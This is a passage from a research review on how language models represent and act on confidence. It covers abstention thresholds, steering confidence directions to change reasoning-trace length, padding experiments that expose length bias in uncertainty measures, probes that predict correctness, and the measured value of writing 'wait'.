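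Phase 4 varied the rule for abstaining rather than the models' confidence. The prompt told each model to abstain if its confidence was below a threshold, which ranged from 0% to 100%. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, and its Phase 1 confidence predicted abstention about as strongly as the threshold did. But it didn't follow the instruction literally, since at 80% confidence it abstained half the time when the threshold was only about 46%. Gemma mostly ignored the original wording, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that worked best.

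The four phases together make a good case that these models act on something like confidence, though that confidence can be a poor guide to whether their answers are right. All four models' ratings of their own answers helped predict when they abstained, even though the ratings separated right from wrong answers less well than the token probabilities did. In Gemma, the token probabilities had an AUROC of only 0.62, and a probe of the activations just before the answer reached 0.59. In Nelson and Narens's terms, Gemma had fairly strong control and weak monitoring. Cao and colleagues' controller experiments suggested the opposite for Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose ratings contained useful information that it didn't act on.

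Abstaining resembles mode choice in that the model decides in one token, from the question alone. But whether to abstain depends on the chance of being wrong, not on how much reasoning would help. Kumaran and colleagues leave open whether confidence also controls verification and backtracking in models that reason.

### Steering confidence inside a reasoning trace

*On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) comes closest to the test this debate needs. It steers a confidence direction in three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models and measures response length. Steering toward confidence from the start shortened responses by 8.4% to 20.0%, depending on the model, and slightly lowered accuracy. Waiting 5,000 tokens before steering recovered some of the lost accuracy.

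Steering toward low confidence had the opposite effect and lengthened the trace. In one set of runs, the researchers steered at points where the model proposed an answer. This added an average of 2,511 tokens when done at proposals partway through the trace, and 370 when done at the final proposal. The models also proposed more answers afterward. Even steering at a single token changed how likely the model was to backtrack and how strongly it favored the closing tag.

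Changing the model's confidence affected trace length, which should not have happened if length were only a by-product of the work a problem needs and the habits of training. This is the most direct support so far for the view that length expresses uncertainty, at least for the decision to stop, though the result doesn't test mode choice.

The longer traces are weaker evidence than the shorter ones. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) steered models toward or away from calling an external tool, a decision with no obvious connection to confidence. In most cases the reasoning became significantly longer, as the models resisted the steering or produced rationalizations for it. Disturbing a model can therefore lengthen its trace regardless of what the steering direction represents. Disturbance alone is a less obvious explanation for shorter traces.

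The shorter traces may not reflect a change in confidence. Steering along the confidence direction affected how readily the models settled on an answer about as much as steering along a separate "commitment" direction did. If the two directions overlap, steering may make the model finish rather than change its estimate of whether it is right. Asking the steered model for its confidence would help test this. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) finds that models store a representation of confidence just after the answer and later read it back when asked for a rating, while steering at the first token of the answer has no effect. If steering that stored representation changed both the rating and the decision to close the trace, the case for a shared signal would be much stronger.

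Researchers can also change confidence without editing the activations directly. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) changed the context around a problem, which made the models reason less. The models also gave their partial solutions the maximum confidence rating significantly more often than in the ordinary context. The change in context affected both confidence and length, but it could have affected each one separately, as in the geometry example, so the result does not show that higher confidence shortened the traces.

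### Adding length without adding information

The reverse experiment lengthens the trace and changes nothing else. *U-Space* put 24 short factual questions, such as the color of snow, to Gemma 4 and recorded its answers after an empty trace. It then filled the trace with counting ("1, 2, 3" and so on, up to 20,000 tokens) and put the same answer after it, checking at every length that the model would still have given that answer by itself. Counting has no bearing on these questions, so a good measure of uncertainty shouldn't change.

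Most of the standard measures changed, but in opposite directions. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave a token. If a 100-token trace has an average surprisal of 0.5 per token, its total is 50. Adding 1,000 counting tokens at 0.01 each raises the total to 60 but lowers the average to about 0.05. A researcher would conclude that the model had become less certain if they used the total, but much more certain if they used the average.

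In the experiment, scores that sum over tokens rose as padding was added, and scores that average over tokens fell toward the value for counting. The researchers' own measure, read from the activations at the end of the trace, changed modestly and then leveled off.

Because the researchers chose the trace length and wrote the filler, the experiment tests the uncertainty measures rather than Gemma's judgment. An uncertainty score calculated from a long trace may partly reflect the number of tokens, which already predicts errors. Across four benchmarks, with three models pooled, the median length of wrong traces was 1.33 to 4.79 times that of right ones. A score summed over the trace will therefore look like a good detector of errors even if it contains no information beyond length.

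To remove this advantage, the researchers sorted responses into ten groups by length and measured discrimination within each group. The table gives averages over the three models and four benchmarks.

| Measure | AUROC, all responses | AUROC, similar lengths |
|---|---|---|
| Length alone | 0.686 | 0.524 |
| TokUR, which sums the effect of small changes to the model's weights | 0.696 | 0.602 |
| Average entropy of the next token | 0.673 | 0.658 |
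| U-Lens, the researchers' combined measure | 0.711 | 0.693 |

Length's ability to predict errors falls almost to chance because length varies little within the groups. Entropy and the U-Lens predict errors almost as well as before, so the models' internal states contain information about errors that length doesn't. However, the comparison still mixes questions of different difficulty.

Steering a model toward confidence shortened its responses by at most a fifth, which is small compared with the wide gap in median length between right and wrong traces. The experiments used different models, and stronger steering might have a larger effect, but these results don't show that confidence explains the whole gap.

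Padding a trace with filler can itself change a model's behavior, so *U-Space*'s check that the answer stayed the same matters. *Why2Speak* (2026) examines models that decide whether to intervene or stay silent. Cutting their reasoning short changed many of these decisions, and replacing the missing part with neutral filler of the same length changed even more. Keeping the first half of the real reasoning moved the decisions back toward the originals, so the content of the reasoning had some influence.

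Reading confidence from the answer after a long trace is also unreliable. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) finds that reasoning raises the probability that vision-language models, which process images as well as text, give to their answers, because the trace converges on a conclusion. Once a model has written "so it must be 42", it will give 42 a high probability whether or not 42 is right. But longer traces went with lower confidence, so length doesn't cause the inflation.

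### Signals that researchers can read

Several groups have found good predictors of correctness inside models. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025; not the AdaptThink team) trained a probe on the hidden states of reasoning models to estimate the chance that each intermediate answer was right. The estimates were accurate and well calibrated, and the probe could often predict correctness before the model had finished writing the answer. Stopping the reasoning once the probe's estimate was high enough cut token use by 24% without lowering performance.

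Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models encode correctness "yet fail to exploit it". There is good evidence that the models encode it, but the saving alone doesn't show that they fail to use it. An outcome reward doesn't penalize extra checking, so a model may continue even if the signal affects its decision to stop. The steering results suggest that confidence influences stopping, though evidently not enough to prevent a lot of unnecessary checking.

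The probe learned from graded answers which activation patterns accompany correct answers, but the model may not respond to those patterns. *Why2Speak* notes that its own probes show when a decision becomes readable, not whether the representation drives behavior. To establish that the representation drives behavior, researchers would have to remove or reverse the probe's direction and see whether the model stopped at different points.

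The same limit applies to signals from token probabilities. In *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) measured entropy and two other kinds of uncertainty at every token of a trace. They summarized each resulting curve by its average near the beginning, middle and end, its slope, and how closely it followed a straight line. Simple classifiers trained on these summaries predicted correctness with an AUROC of up to 0.807 across five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

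Most kinds of uncertainty were higher throughout wrong traces than right ones and fell less as the trace went on, as we would expect if only the right traces were settling on an answer. But the simpler classifier's AUROC varied across models, from 0.727 to 0.807 on GSM8K and from 0.519 to 0.799 on ProntoQA, a set of small logic problems. For some models on ProntoQA, the curve therefore predicted correctness barely better than chance.

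The AUROC on GSM8K still reached 0.801 with only the first 300 tokens. Grünefeld and colleagues take this as a sign that errors show up early. Three hundred tokens may not be very early, since ordinary models in Fan and colleagues' experiments needed only 200 to 250 tokens for a whole GSM8K problem. High uncertainty near the start could also come from the question, in which case the curve would mostly separate hard questions from easy ones.

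The U-Lens goes further towards connecting what researchers measure inside a model with what the model does. Instead of using graded answers, the researchers took published lists of words that express doubt ("ambiguous", "contradictory") and certainty ("unquestionably"), found the internal directions that would lead the model to say each word, and subtracted one group from the other. The measure doesn't depend on the model writing the words. In the 77% of Gemma 4's traces that contained none of the doubt words, it predicted errors just as well as in the full set.

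Adding these directions to the activations made models hesitate and express less confidence even on simple questions, which is causal evidence that the directions affect what the models write. The evidence consists of examples, though, and pushing a model toward words that express doubt would probably produce doubtful text even if the model never uses these directions to judge its own work.

### Whether writing "wait" helps

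Expressions of doubt are part of the trace, so researchers can test their effects without access to activations. Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on eight Qwen3 and Gemma 4 models in *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough*. They chose mathematics and science problems that each model solved 25% to 75% of the time, and found 13,400 places where the models had written one of nine expressions such as "wait" or "hmm".

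From each place, they sampled eight continuations that kept the expression and eight in which the model couldn't use any of the nine. The effect of the doubt is the difference in the share of right answers:

$$\Delta V = V_{\text{with doubt}} - V_{\text{without doubt}}$$

Both sets start from the same half-finished trace, so neither the difficulty of the question nor an earlier mistake can explain the difference. This is a big improvement on the method of Nyandwi and colleagues, who compared responses that happened to contain doubt with responses that didn't.

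Small models often expressed doubt but gained little from it. The benefit grew substantially with model size, and it occurred mostly where the model was uncertain about the answer and at least one continuation could reach the right one. Lee and colleagues conclude that doubt helps a model reach solutions it is already capable of finding, but doesn't supply knowledge it lacks. Inserting a prompt such as "Wait, is that correct?" into failing traces helped only modestly, while a relevant hint from a stronger model helped much more.

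The boundary between those two kinds of failure is rough because it depends on only eight continuations. A model with a one-in-ten chance of success from a given point would fail all eight 43% of the time, and would then seem to lack the knowledge. If the ban on doubt lasted for the whole continuation, the comparison also measures the value of being able to express doubt from then on, not the value of a single "wait".

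The effect of model size is the most informative result about self-knowledge. If models said "wait" only when they had noticed a real problem, and then fixed it, small models should benefit too. Their doubt looks more like a habit, perhaps learned from the traces they trained on. Expressing doubt helps the larger models, but the experiment starts after the model has expressed doubt, so it can't show what led the model to do so. A larger model could say "wait" just as routinely and be better at rechecking its work.

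Lee and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter model, FlyBy-4B, to decide when to stop relying on its own reasoning and ask a stronger model a question. Its reinforcement learning reward subtracts a penalty for asking from the reward for a right answer. On 50 problems, the researchers compared letting the model ask its question with blocking the question and making it keep thinking for up to 512 tokens. Asking raised the chance of success by an average of 5.3 percentage points, while thinking longer had essentially no effect.

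The model therefore asked for help at points where more thinking had little value, and adaptive reasoning requires distinguishing these from points where more thinking would help. However, there is no comparison with points where the model didn't ask. If another 512 tokens would rarely have helped there either, the model may not be especially able to tell when more reasoning would be of little use.
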